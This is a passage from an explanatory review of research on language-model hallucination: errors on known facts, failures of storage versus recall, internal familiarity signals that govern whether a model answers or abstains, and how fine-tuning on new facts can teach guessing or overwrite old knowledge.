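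### Right six times, then wrong

Simhi and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B questions from the standard collections TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each prompt began with three solved examples. The model answered each question six times, once by always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of one) and five times with some randomness. Each answer was limited to five tokens. If none of the six answers matched the reference, the researchers labeled the question HK−, a hallucination from lack of knowledge. If all six matched, they counted the fact as known, and labeled a wrong answer to the same question under another prompt HK+, a hallucination despite knowledge. They left out the questions in between, about 5% of the total.

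They then asked the known questions again in four settings:

- **Truthful:** the prompt asks for accurate, factual answers.
- **Persona:** the request comes in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother or a bartender.
- **Alice-Bob:** a story with spelling mistakes describes a hard test on which Bob, the weaker student, needs only a pass.
- **Snowballing:** three questions with wrong answers come first, such as Berlin for the capital of France.

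Finally, they took 500 errors of each type and added an instruction to give answers that are "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text". The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three models. In the last two columns, the range also covers both collections.

| Setting | Errors on known facts, TriviaQA | Errors on known facts, Natural Questions | HK+ errors repaired | HK− errors repaired |
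|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% | 16.6–34.2% | 1.6–2.4% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% | 21.4–35.2% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% | 16.6–28.0% | 0.8–2.4% |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% | 9.0–51.0% | 1.2–2.8% |

The snowballing results partly reflect how readily a model follows a misleading context, but the models also got 4% to 12% of known facts wrong in the truthful setting, where the context contained nothing misleading.

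The model may have been only barely able to recall some of these facts. When Simhi and colleagues changed the knowledge test's examples, randomness or answer length, pairs of versions agreed on 92% to 94% of questions on average. Agreement fell to about 80% when one version had no solved examples. The milder settings had one example and the knowledge test had three, so that difference could account for some of the errors.

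In models this small, missing knowledge explains most wrong answers to trivia questions. In the truthful setting, Llama made 842 errors on TriviaQA questions it had answered correctly six times, compared with 7,356 questions it had never answered correctly. Across the three models and both collections, HK+ errors made up between 4% and 10% of the two types combined.

### What the repairs show

The last two columns of the table are the best evidence that the two kinds of error need different remedies. The corrective instruction contains no facts, so a correct answer after it must come from the model's weights. It corrected roughly 9% to 51% of HK+ errors and 1% to 3% of HK− errors, and Simhi and colleagues attribute even the HK− corrections to questions they had wrongly classed as unknown. A better prompt may therefore be enough when the model holds the fact, but otherwise it needs an outside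 source or has to abstain.

However, the contrast partly results from how the questions were selected. The model answers every HK+ question correctly under a different prompt, so almost any change of prompt might restore the right answer. In the truthful setting, the model made its errors after being told to be accurate, and a second such instruction corrected up to a third of them. The researchers got similar results with another wording, but it also asked for accuracy, so an irrelevant sentence would be a better control.

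A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by changing the model's activations instead of the prompt. It computed the average difference between activations for correct and hallucinated answers and added it while the model was answering, a technique known as steering. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. HK+ errors were again corrected more often, though the gap was narrower than with the instruction. When *HACK* replaced the snowballing setting with ordinary requests for help, the models still got 4% to 11% of known facts wrong.

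Both studies cover only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answers of a few words, and facts the model either knows well or doesn't know at all. Most HK+ errors remained after both remedies, so an error isn't necessarily easy to fix just because the model knows the answer.

### Storage and recall in larger models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked whether the largest models fail because they haven't stored facts or because they can't recall them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the missing fact. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were right. It counted as known if it passed the same threshold on each of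 four questions, which covered both directions in two wordings each.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, however, frontier models failed to recall a quarter to a third of them, and with reasoning they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became a larger part of the remaining errors.

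The definitions widen the gap, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only after four. The storage test also supplies about a hundred words of context, which could help a model infer the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. But strict scoring can't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder. So a model that can't name the band that played its first concert at a certain club may still pick the band out of a list.

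Rare facts show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-read pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-read. Some of the errors on obscure subjects that earlier research attributed to missing knowledge may therefore be failures of recall. These results cover only facts found on Wikipedia, so they give no reason to think that models have stored 95% of more specialist details, such as those in a paper with a dozen citations.

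Calderon and colleagues found that rewording questions made no significant difference to overall performance in any of 104 comparisons. This is compatible with Simhi and colleagues' finding that small changes to a prompt cause errors, because overall performance can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Calderon and colleagues also reworded the question itself, whereas Simhi and colleagues changed the text around it.

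Reasoning helped models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. These questions need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that the extra computation mainly helps the model find facts it has already stored. The corrective instruction, which also adds no facts, likewise worked much better when the model had stored the fact.

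### Shortcuts past known facts

A model can also recall the relevant facts separately but fail to combine them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One asks which theoretical physicist, Albert Einstein or Edward Witten, gave a certain lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein fits every detail except the last. In separate conversations, the researchers asked directly whether each man had received the prize.

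| | Errors, less reasoning | Errors, more reasoning | Errors with both facts right, less reasoning | Errors with both facts right, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58% | 53% |

The last two columns give the share of each model's errors where it had answered both direct questions correctly. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight configurations made no errors, so the models could compare the candidates when given the facts.

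A single yes-or-no question is a weak test of knowledge, because a guess is right half the time. Claude with less reasoning made 699 errors. It had answered both direct questions correctly in 424 of these cases, one in 266 and neither in 9. If it had guessed at random whenever it lacked a fact, luck would account for about 257 of the 424, leaving 167, or 24% of its errors. The same correction leaves about 60% for Gemini with more reasoning and nothing for Claude with more reasoning. Models probably do make some errors despite knowing the relevant facts, but the published shares are likely to overstate how many.

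Hu and colleagues explain the errors by the frequency of associations in the training data. In their mathematical model, a language model takes the shortcut if it was common enough in pretraining compared with the path to the right answer. The proof assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two, which is a large part of what needs explaining. They couldn't measure the frequencies, and a simple preference for famous names doesn't fit the results, since every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

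Their second test almost entirely rules out missing knowledge as a cause of error, because the prompt states the decisive detail in each of its 500 everyday choices. In the paper's introductory example, a car wash is 50 metres away, and many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Error rates on the test ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The bad advice about the car wash shows that a familiar association can override information the model plainly has, though it is hardly a hallucination in the sense of a false statement about the world.

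### Is failed recall still a data problem?

A model can fail to recall a fact because of how its training data presented it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a model's ability to retrieve a fact depends strongly on how varied the pretraining text about it is. Without paraphrases, reordered sentences or translations, a model could memorise a fact and still score 0% on questions about it, regardless of later instruction training. They recommend using small auxiliary models to rewrite pretraining text, and adding question-and-answer examples before pretraining ends.

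Better factual data can increase the number of facts a model knows and also lower its error rate on those facts, so errors on known facts don't prove that data doesn't matter. Rewritten text adds no new facts, but it is still factual data, and it makes existing facts easier for the model to use. This effect also fits the larger models' results, since people restate popular facts in many ways and rare ones in few.

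The reply doesn't establish that better data alone would be enough. Reasoning fixed about half of the failures in the strongest models with no change to their training data. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, the models recalled each fact correctly six times out of six, then made an error when the surrounding text changed. More varied training text might make recall more reliable in such cases, but the experiments tested models that were already trained, so we can't tell from them by how much.

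Failed recall is also not a form of compliance. Nobody had suggested an Arctic fox, and the model had been told to be accurate before it made the error. Readiness to answer matters only after recall fails, when the model either gives the best candidate it has or abstains. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, more than 95% of the responses were plainly right or wrong, though the prompts called for a bare answer.

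Training a model to abstain more would prevent some of these errors, but the model would also withhold answers it could have given. Other errors would remain, because models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have the correct knowledge, as Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*.

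## How a model tells whether it knows: familiarity and the decision to answer

When a model can't recall a fact, either of two failures can lead it to state a falsehood. Its internal signals may fail to indicate that the fact is missing, or they may indicate this and the model may answer anyway. Users can't tell which has happened, because both failures produce a confident wrong answer. Distinguishing them requires examining the model's activations as well as its answers. The first failure calls for a better internal signal, and the second for training the model to act on the signal it has.

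### Directions that mark a subject as known or unknown

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

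They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into a large number of directions, few of which are active at any moment. For each direction they computed

separation = (share of known subjects on which it is active) − (share of unknown subjects on which it is active)

A direction that scores close to 1 is active almost only on known subjects, and one that scores close to −1 almost only on unknown ones. The researchers found both kinds, mostly in the middle layers, and the best of them distinguished known from unknown subjects across all four types. The known-entity direction was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity direction on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men", an invented film.

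Steering experiments showed that these directions affect the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent a fact about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added directions were also about twice the size of the model's normal activations at those layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the directions affect behavior in ordinary use.

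Besides triggering a refusal, the unknown-entity direction reduces how much later parts of the network attend to the name. Those parts normally retrieve the subject's attributes, so a model steered with this direction may decline to discuss a famous player partly because it has failed to retrieve the facts.

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, but the same directions also affect refusals in the chat model. Google included examples that encourage refusals in the chat model's post-training. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the familiarity signal and post-training to connect it to abstention. If so, a model can learn to recognise unfamiliar subjects without learning to decline questions about them.

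### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar pathway in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable substitute for part of the network from 30 million "features", which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used it to trace which features led to a given reply, then tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

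In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one group of features pushes the model to say that it can't answer. These features are active by default when the prompt is formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. Features that respond to known subjects and known answers suppress them, which lets the model answer.

The researchers tested this with the name Michael Batkin, which is unfamiliar to the model. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball. When they asked the question as a user would, it responded with an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of him. The weights were the same in both cases and the fact was missing in both, which is further evidence that the tendency to guess can change while knowledge stays fixed. For Michael Jordan, the known-answer features suppressed the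 refusal and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers switched those features on for Batkin, the model named sports apparently at random, including chess.

The same pathway explains one hallucination that the researchers did not induce. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name activated some of the known-answer features, though less strongly than Jordan's did, even though the model lacked the answer. Those features then suppressed the features for declining. When the researchers inhibited the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors.

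Its choice of a famous paper is typical. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), roughly 40% to 70% of the people, works and other things that models wrongly named were more popular than the correct answers.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of this mechanism. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Their method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The study therefore shows that a familiar name can cause a hallucination in this way, but it doesn't measure how many hallucinations have this cause.

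### One question, three names

In simplified form, a model answers if its familiarity with a subject, f, is above a threshold, t, and otherwise abstains. Suppose users ask for a paper by each of three people: Marie Curie, someone with an invented name, and a minor author whose papers are missing from the training data but whose name appears there in conference programmes and acknowledgements.

| | Familiarity f | Paper in the weights? | Reply if t = 0.5 | Reply if t = 0 |
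|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 0.95 | yes | right answer | right answer |
| Minor author | 0.6 | no | false answer | false answer |
| Invented name | 0.1 | no | abstains | false answer |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model behaves much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. It gives a false answer only about the minor author, because f measures how well the model recognises the author's name, but the user asked about a paper. This error comes from an undetected gap. With a threshold of 0, the model also gives a false answer about the invented name, although that name's familiarity is only 0.1. This second error comes from an ignored gap, and a higher threshold would fix it.

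Raising the threshold to 0.7 would stop the false answer about the minor author too, but the model would then decline questions about everyone else with a familiarity of 0.6, including authors whose papers it can name. A signal that tracks whether the model knows the particular fact would be a better remedy. Ferrando and colleagues' labels don't test for such a signal, because a player counts as known if the model has two facts about him, even if it lacks the rest.

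Under this rule, G, the guessing tendency in the earlier formula, is the share of knowledge gaps for which f is above t. G can rise because the threshold falls or because the model becomes familiar with more of the subjects it lacks facts about.

Real people fall all along this scale, and their place on it depends on the model. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asks 36 frontier models about a named person and gives them the option of replying "unknown". A model counts as recognising the person if it gives at least one specific, verified fact that wasn't in the prompt. A score of 0.12 means that about four of the 36 models recognise the person. It doesn't show whether the other 32 refused to answer or invented a biography, because both count as zero.

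### Gaps that a model registers and ignores

The clearest case of models ignoring gaps in their knowledge comes from Bielik, a family of Polish models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four of them, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented Polish athletes. A probe read each model's activations just before the first word of the answer. It separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, so it was not merely detecting odd-looking names.

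The models hardly ever acted on this information. Their 2,520 answers included only two refusals and one hedged reply, although two thirds were about obscure or invented athletes. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged abstention, but Google's Gemma-4-12B received the same prompt and refused all five times for 28 of the obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. Brzezinka attributes Bielik's behaviour to how its developers tuned it.

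"Ignored" may be slightly too strong, because a probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Bielik's familiarity signal may have no connection to the choice between answering and abstaining. Either way, Bielik lacks a learned response to the signal.

In Gemma-4-12B, familiarity and the decision to answer are connected. A follow-up paper, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), reports that steering the model towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of them. Random changes of the same size never produced a refusal. This extends Ferrando and colleagues' result to a newer and somewhat larger Gemma model, in which steering towards "familiar" had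 a much bigger effect than in their study.

The experiment covers one model and 42 athletes per group. Brzezinka also applied the change throughout each answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's own familiarity signal at the end of the question causes its refusals. Familiarity is evidently not the only influence. Gemma refused to answer 52% to 64% of questions about real people and 3% of questions about cities, which Brzezinka interprets as a learned caution about biographies. The threshold in the rule above therefore depends on the kind of question.

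The follow-up tested the largest model from each of four families for refusals, and the other three (Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B) produced none in 1,600 answers each. Qwen3-14B may have both failures. A probe separated invented from real names with a score of 0.86, yet the model answered questions about the invented ones. Among real subjects, the probe's familiarity score hardly rose with popularity, so the model may not detect that its training data contained very little about the obscure ones.

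### How more text could increase guessing

A page can mention a person without containing the detail that someone will later ask for. Each extra conference programme that lists the minor author makes the name more familiar, but none of them names the author's papers. If familiarity passes the threshold before the model has learned any of the papers, the model will start to invent titles where it used to abstain. Adding the papers to the training data, often enough for the model to retain them, would solve the problem for that author. The risk comes from partial coverage, and most subjects are only partly covered in any real corpus.

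Recognition seems to come well before reliable detail. The smallest Bielik model separated famous from invented athletes with a score of 0.99, but under strict marking it got all five answers right for none of the 42 famous athletes. The 11-billion-parameter model did so for 19. Under more lenient marking, the counts were 6 and 33. This comparison varies model size rather than the amount of training text, so it is only indirect evidence about data.

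A model can also learn few facts from added text. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued pretraining existing models on new documents and found that their gains on facts about rare subjects were small and short-lived, and that they never learned the facts about some subjects. The study did not measure whether the subjects' names had become more familiar to the models.

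Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, come closest to an experiment on exposure. They further trained three small models on 50 pairs of fictional people who shared four facts and differed in one. When the training text repeated a shared fact more often for one person than for the other, that fact later shifted the model's preference towards that person, even though it was true of both. The shift grew with the imbalance in all three models. Uneven repetition of true statements can therefore bias an answer. But the models had to choose between two candidates, so the experiment doesn't show whether extra exposure makes a model less likely to abstain.

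There is also evidence that training on more text can help a model recognise its gaps. PLLuM's developers further trained existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, on Polish text. Brzezinka measured how closely familiarity tracked the popularity of Polish people and places, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The figure rose from 0.19 to 0.36 for the Llama model and from 0.10 to 0.28 for the Mistral one. PLLuM's later instruction training may have contributed to the increases, but a model needs a signal that distinguishes obscure subjects from famous ones to detect those it only half knows.

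PLLuM-12B did not use that signal to abstain. It never refused to answer, although it gave mostly correct answers about only 25 of 240 real subjects. Brzezinka doesn't report how often the original Mistral model refused these questions, so the comparison can't show whether the extra text increased guessing. But training on a large amount of additional Polish text was not enough to make the model abstain.

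### Real but obscure, or wholly invented

If familiarity governs whether models answer, they should guess most about subjects they half know. The short-question test by Fan and colleagues fits this prediction, since models abstained more often on made-up artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. The real items were works by little-known artists in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. The test had 50 questions of each kind and used the same wording for real and invented items.

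Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the traces that obscure items leave in the training data, though they did not examine activations. Their second reason, which doesn't depend on familiarity, is that a guess about a real item has some chance of being right. They also found that GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning on, particularly on the obscure items. Reasoning doesn't change how often a name appeared in training, so the model must sometimes find out that it doesn't know an answer by trying to recall it and failing.

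Gemma-4-12B didn't follow this pattern. It consistently refused to answer about 28 of the obscure athletes and 24 of the invented ones, a difference in the opposite direction but small enough to be chance. One possible reason is that refusal depends more on how familiar a name looks than on whether the person exists. Lower-league athletes barely appear in a training corpus, while an invented name can resemble a famous one. The invented names were in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz", which is close to the name of the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

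### What would refute the account

If this mechanism explains hallucination in general, models decide whether to answer largely by how familiar the subject is, and false answers are concentrated on subjects they recognize but know too little about. Researchers could test this directly by taking a model that can abstain, training it on facts about invented people that leave out their birthplaces, and then asking it where those people were born. If the model abstained as often as it had before the training, familiarity would not be driving its guesses, and the argument that more text can increase guessing would fail.

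Familiarity should also predict which questions a model guesses on when it doesn't know the answer, but the evidence is mixed. Among famous athletes, familiarity predicted Gemma-4-12B's refusals very well, with a score of 0.96. Among obscure and invented athletes, the score was about 0.6, which is not reliably better than chance, although steering still changed the refusals. If larger studies also found no relationship among subjects that models know little about, the natural familiarity signal would explain much less than the steering experiments suggest. A finding that steering has no effect in current frontier models would also count against the account, but none of these studies examined those models.

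The most serious challenge comes from errors that leave no internal sign of a gap. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that when a false answer comes from a strong but misleading association in the training data, the model's internal processing resembles that of correct recall. They conclude that its activations mainly reflect whether it is drawing on stored associations, not whether the answer is true. A pathway that switches off for familiar subjects can't stop such errors. If most hallucinations in current models were of this kind, the pathway would explain only a minority of them.

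The Bielik models show this limit. Their activations indicate that the name Roman Lewandowicz is unfamiliar, but Brzezinka found no measure that reliably predicted when a model would falsely credit Robert Lewandowski with winning a world championship.

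## How accurate training examples can teach a model to guess

Post-training can teach a model to abstain when a subject is unfamiliar, as it apparently did with Gemma 2. It can also teach a model to answer anyway, even if every training example is true. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued this in a 2023 lecture, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. His argument concerns fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case questions with written answers for the model to imitate.

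The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the argument with two examples. One asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If a model learned this fact in pretraining, the example adds nothing new about the film but teaches the model to give an answer it already has. The other example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the model's weights don't contain that fact, the example trains it to produce a title anyway.

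The opposite mistake is also possible. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, which restates and extends Schulman's argument, considers developers who train one model on another's replies. The two models probably know different facts. When the first model replies "I don't know" to a question that the second could answer, the second learns to withhold the answer. What an example teaches therefore depends on the model as well as the world:

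| | Example gives the true answer | Example says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model holds the fact | Teaches recall | Teaches withholding |
| Model lacks the fact | Teaches guessing | Teaches abstention |

Goldberg adds that a model can respond in two ways to a training answer it doesn't know. It can memorise that one question and answer, which he considers harmless but of little use, since the training is meant to help it handle other questions. Or it can generalise, carrying the habit of making up answers over to other questions. His argument doesn't establish how often each happens. Later experiments found evidence of both, and also found that memorising does its own harm, because new facts can overwrite old ones. In the earlier formula, overwriting lowers K, the share of questions whose answers the model holds, or raises s, its error rate on those facts. Learning to guess affects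 G, the guessing tendency. Researchers often call both results hallucination, although they need different remedies.

### New facts that damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on simple factual questions such as where a place is or whom someone married. They first collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and sorted the questions into four groups:

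- **Highly known** (24%): the model's most likely answer was right with every prompt.
- **Maybe known** (23%): its most likely answer was right with some prompts.
- **Weakly known** (17%): its most likely answer was never right, but some randomly sampled answers were.
- **Unknown** (36%): none of the answers was right.

They then built training sets of 6,142 examples that differed in the share of unknown facts. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training examples, so the model had to answer them from what it already knew.

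The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, a model trained without the unknown examples scored about the same. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen, with larger drops when a larger share of the facts was unknown.

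Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in a formula fitted to results from all the training sets:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If a tenth of the training set consists of unknown facts and the model learns them all, its accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were missing from the training data, though the effect was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0. Learning the locations of obscure places, for example, could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

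The effect is clearest when all the training examples come from one group. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

| Training examples | Highly known questions, best point | Highly known questions, 50 passes | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7 | 98.4 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
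| Maybe known | 98.4 | 97.5 | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Weakly known | 95.0 | 73.5 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 55.8 | 37.5 | 25.8 |

After 50 training passes through true facts that were new to it, the model got 44% of the questions in the group it had known best wrong. Learning the new facts had made it worse at recalling the old ones.

Stopping early or filtering out the unknown examples prevents most of this damage. Early stopping is harder to apply when a developer trains a model on many tasks at once, because the best stopping point may differ from task to task. Filtering doesn't help a developer who wants to add those facts, and it removes questions that could have shown the model when to abstain. Examples from the "maybe known" group gave the highest overall accuracy, ahead of facts the model already knew well, because they taught it to recall facts it had recalled only some of the time.

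Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support, and cite the damage to other kinds of question as evidence. But their main measure is accuracy, which would also fall if training had overwritten what the model knew. When they also counted abstentions, using a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the model answered every test question both at its best point in training and after 50 passes through the data. Its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between those points, which shows that it gave more wrong answers about facts it had held, but it couldn't have become more willing to answer. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have forgotten those facts or may still hold them but fail to produce them, and they count both cases as hallucinations.

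*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found the same pattern and describes it as forgetting. Accuracy on known facts that were left out of the training data reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. The decline levelled off once the model had learned them. When the researchers repeated the run without the new facts, accuracy stayed stable, so the new facts caused the decline, not fine-tuning in general.

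A model can forget some facts even when its training data contains no unknown facts. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the same four groups and trained two models only on "maybe known" examples. In Qwen2-7B, 21% of the highly known facts dropped to a lower group, and 9% dropped so far that the model's most likely answer was never right. The figures for LLaMA3-8B were 14% and 1%. Some facts change groups whenever researchers repeat the test, because the prompts and answers vary at random, but Li and colleagues attribute a significant part of the movement to training. The models also improved on many other facts, including some that were not in the training data.

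### What happens inside the model

Invented people make it easier to study how new facts displace old ones, because researchers know exactly which facts a model has seen. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 44-million-parameter model on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of residence. The wording varies between biographies, and the researchers tested the model on each person with wordings it hadn't seen for that person.

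Fine-tuning the trained model on new people made its performance on the original ones collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing biographies of the original people into the new data, a technique called replay, helped the model recover some of what it had lost but didn't prevent the initial drop. Some of the old knowledge survived even without replay.

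The damage seems to occur mainly in the feed-forward layers, which store associations such as a name and a birthplace. The attention layers, which direct information from the name to the answer, barely changed during fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main results in a tiny network that had a feed-forward layer but no attention. Both findings make overwriting a more likely explanation for the collapse than a change in how the model responds to questions.

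They found no such collapse when they fine-tuned a model on people it had already encountered. In one experiment, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared in pretraining more often than the other 120,000 people, and the model got about half of the details about those 120,000 right. Further training on them raised the figure to nearly 70% without a collapse. Extra training on facts the model has seen but only partly learned may therefore be much safer than introducing new facts late in training.

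### Learning to answer without the fact

To find out whether examples teach a model to guess, an experiment has to let the model abstain. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with Llama 2 7B and questions from TriviaQA. They estimated how unfamiliar each question was by asking the base model 12 times and counting its wrong answers. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model:

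| Training examples | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| True answers to every question | More wrong answers |
| True answers to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" replies, spread at random | A similar mixture at every level of familiarity |

The first version was trained only on true answers and still guessed when it lacked a fact. The third was trained on as many abstentions as the second but didn't learn when to abstain, because its abstentions were unrelated to which facts it had. This is close to a direct test of Schulman's argument, and the "I don't know" examples helped only when they matched the model's own gaps.

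Kang and colleagues explain the result as a "blind guess". Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the written answers. On a familiar question, the model can do this by using what it already knows. On unfamiliar questions it has little to draw on, but it can still reduce the total loss by learning which kinds of answer such questions usually get:

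blind guess = the distribution P that minimises Σ loss(P, sᵢ)

P assigns a probability to each possible answer and is the same for every question. The sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, and sᵢ is the written answer to the i-th of them. When the model learns by imitation, the best P matches how often each answer occurs in these examples. The blind guess is therefore "I don't know" if every unfamiliar example has that answer, and a name if the examples contain many different names.

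A multiple-choice experiment confirmed this prediction. It compared two versions of a model whose training differed only in the answers to unfamiliar questions. For one version, those answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the other, half were B and half were C. Both versions favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first version moved towards an even spread over all four letters, and the second towards an even split between B and C.

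These experiments change how a model responds to gaps in its knowledge, so they are evidence of learning to guess, not of overwriting. They also support premise 4 as stated, since true answers alone didn't teach the model to abstain. They don't show that true answers made the model guess more than it did before fine-tuning, which would require a comparison with how often the same model abstained before training, or after training only on familiar facts.

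It is harder to tell which harm explains the evidence from longer answers. Gekhman and colleagues describe a study by Lin and others that fine-tuned a model on text written either by a pretrained model from memory or by a version of it that could look up documents. The text written with lookup should have introduced more new facts, yet the model trained on it was less factual. This fits the imitation argument well, but the new facts could also have damaged what the model already knew.

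### Does this apply to pretraining?

One objection is that these results come from small fine-tuning runs, while developers add most facts in pretraining. Readers raised a version of this objection in 2023 under Goldberg's post. One argued that Schulman's reasoning holds only if fine-tuning does not change the model's stored knowledge, and that a run which updates every weight amounts to more pretraining. Another pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models trained on example answers hallucinated less than their base models.

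The 2024 experiment on PaLM 2-S partly answers the first objection, because the researchers updated every weight and the harm still appeared. Their results are also consistent with the InstructGPT finding. Learning known examples raised accuracy by nearly as much as learning unknown ones lowered it, so fine-tuning on mostly familiar material could reduce errors overall even if the unfamiliar examples did some harm.

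But the objection is right about overwriting. The damage in these experiments occurs because the model learns one set of facts and then trains on another set that leaves out the first. Ordinary pretraining mixes old and new facts, and Zucchet and colleagues' model learned about its 64,000 people this way without trouble. Gekhman and colleagues trained on a few thousand examples up to 50 times, at a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Developers who continue pretraining typically vary that rate, and the researchers leave open how training on new facts would affect a model in that case. The drop from 95.6% to 55.8% therefore can't be used to predict the effect of adding a million documents to a large pretraining run.

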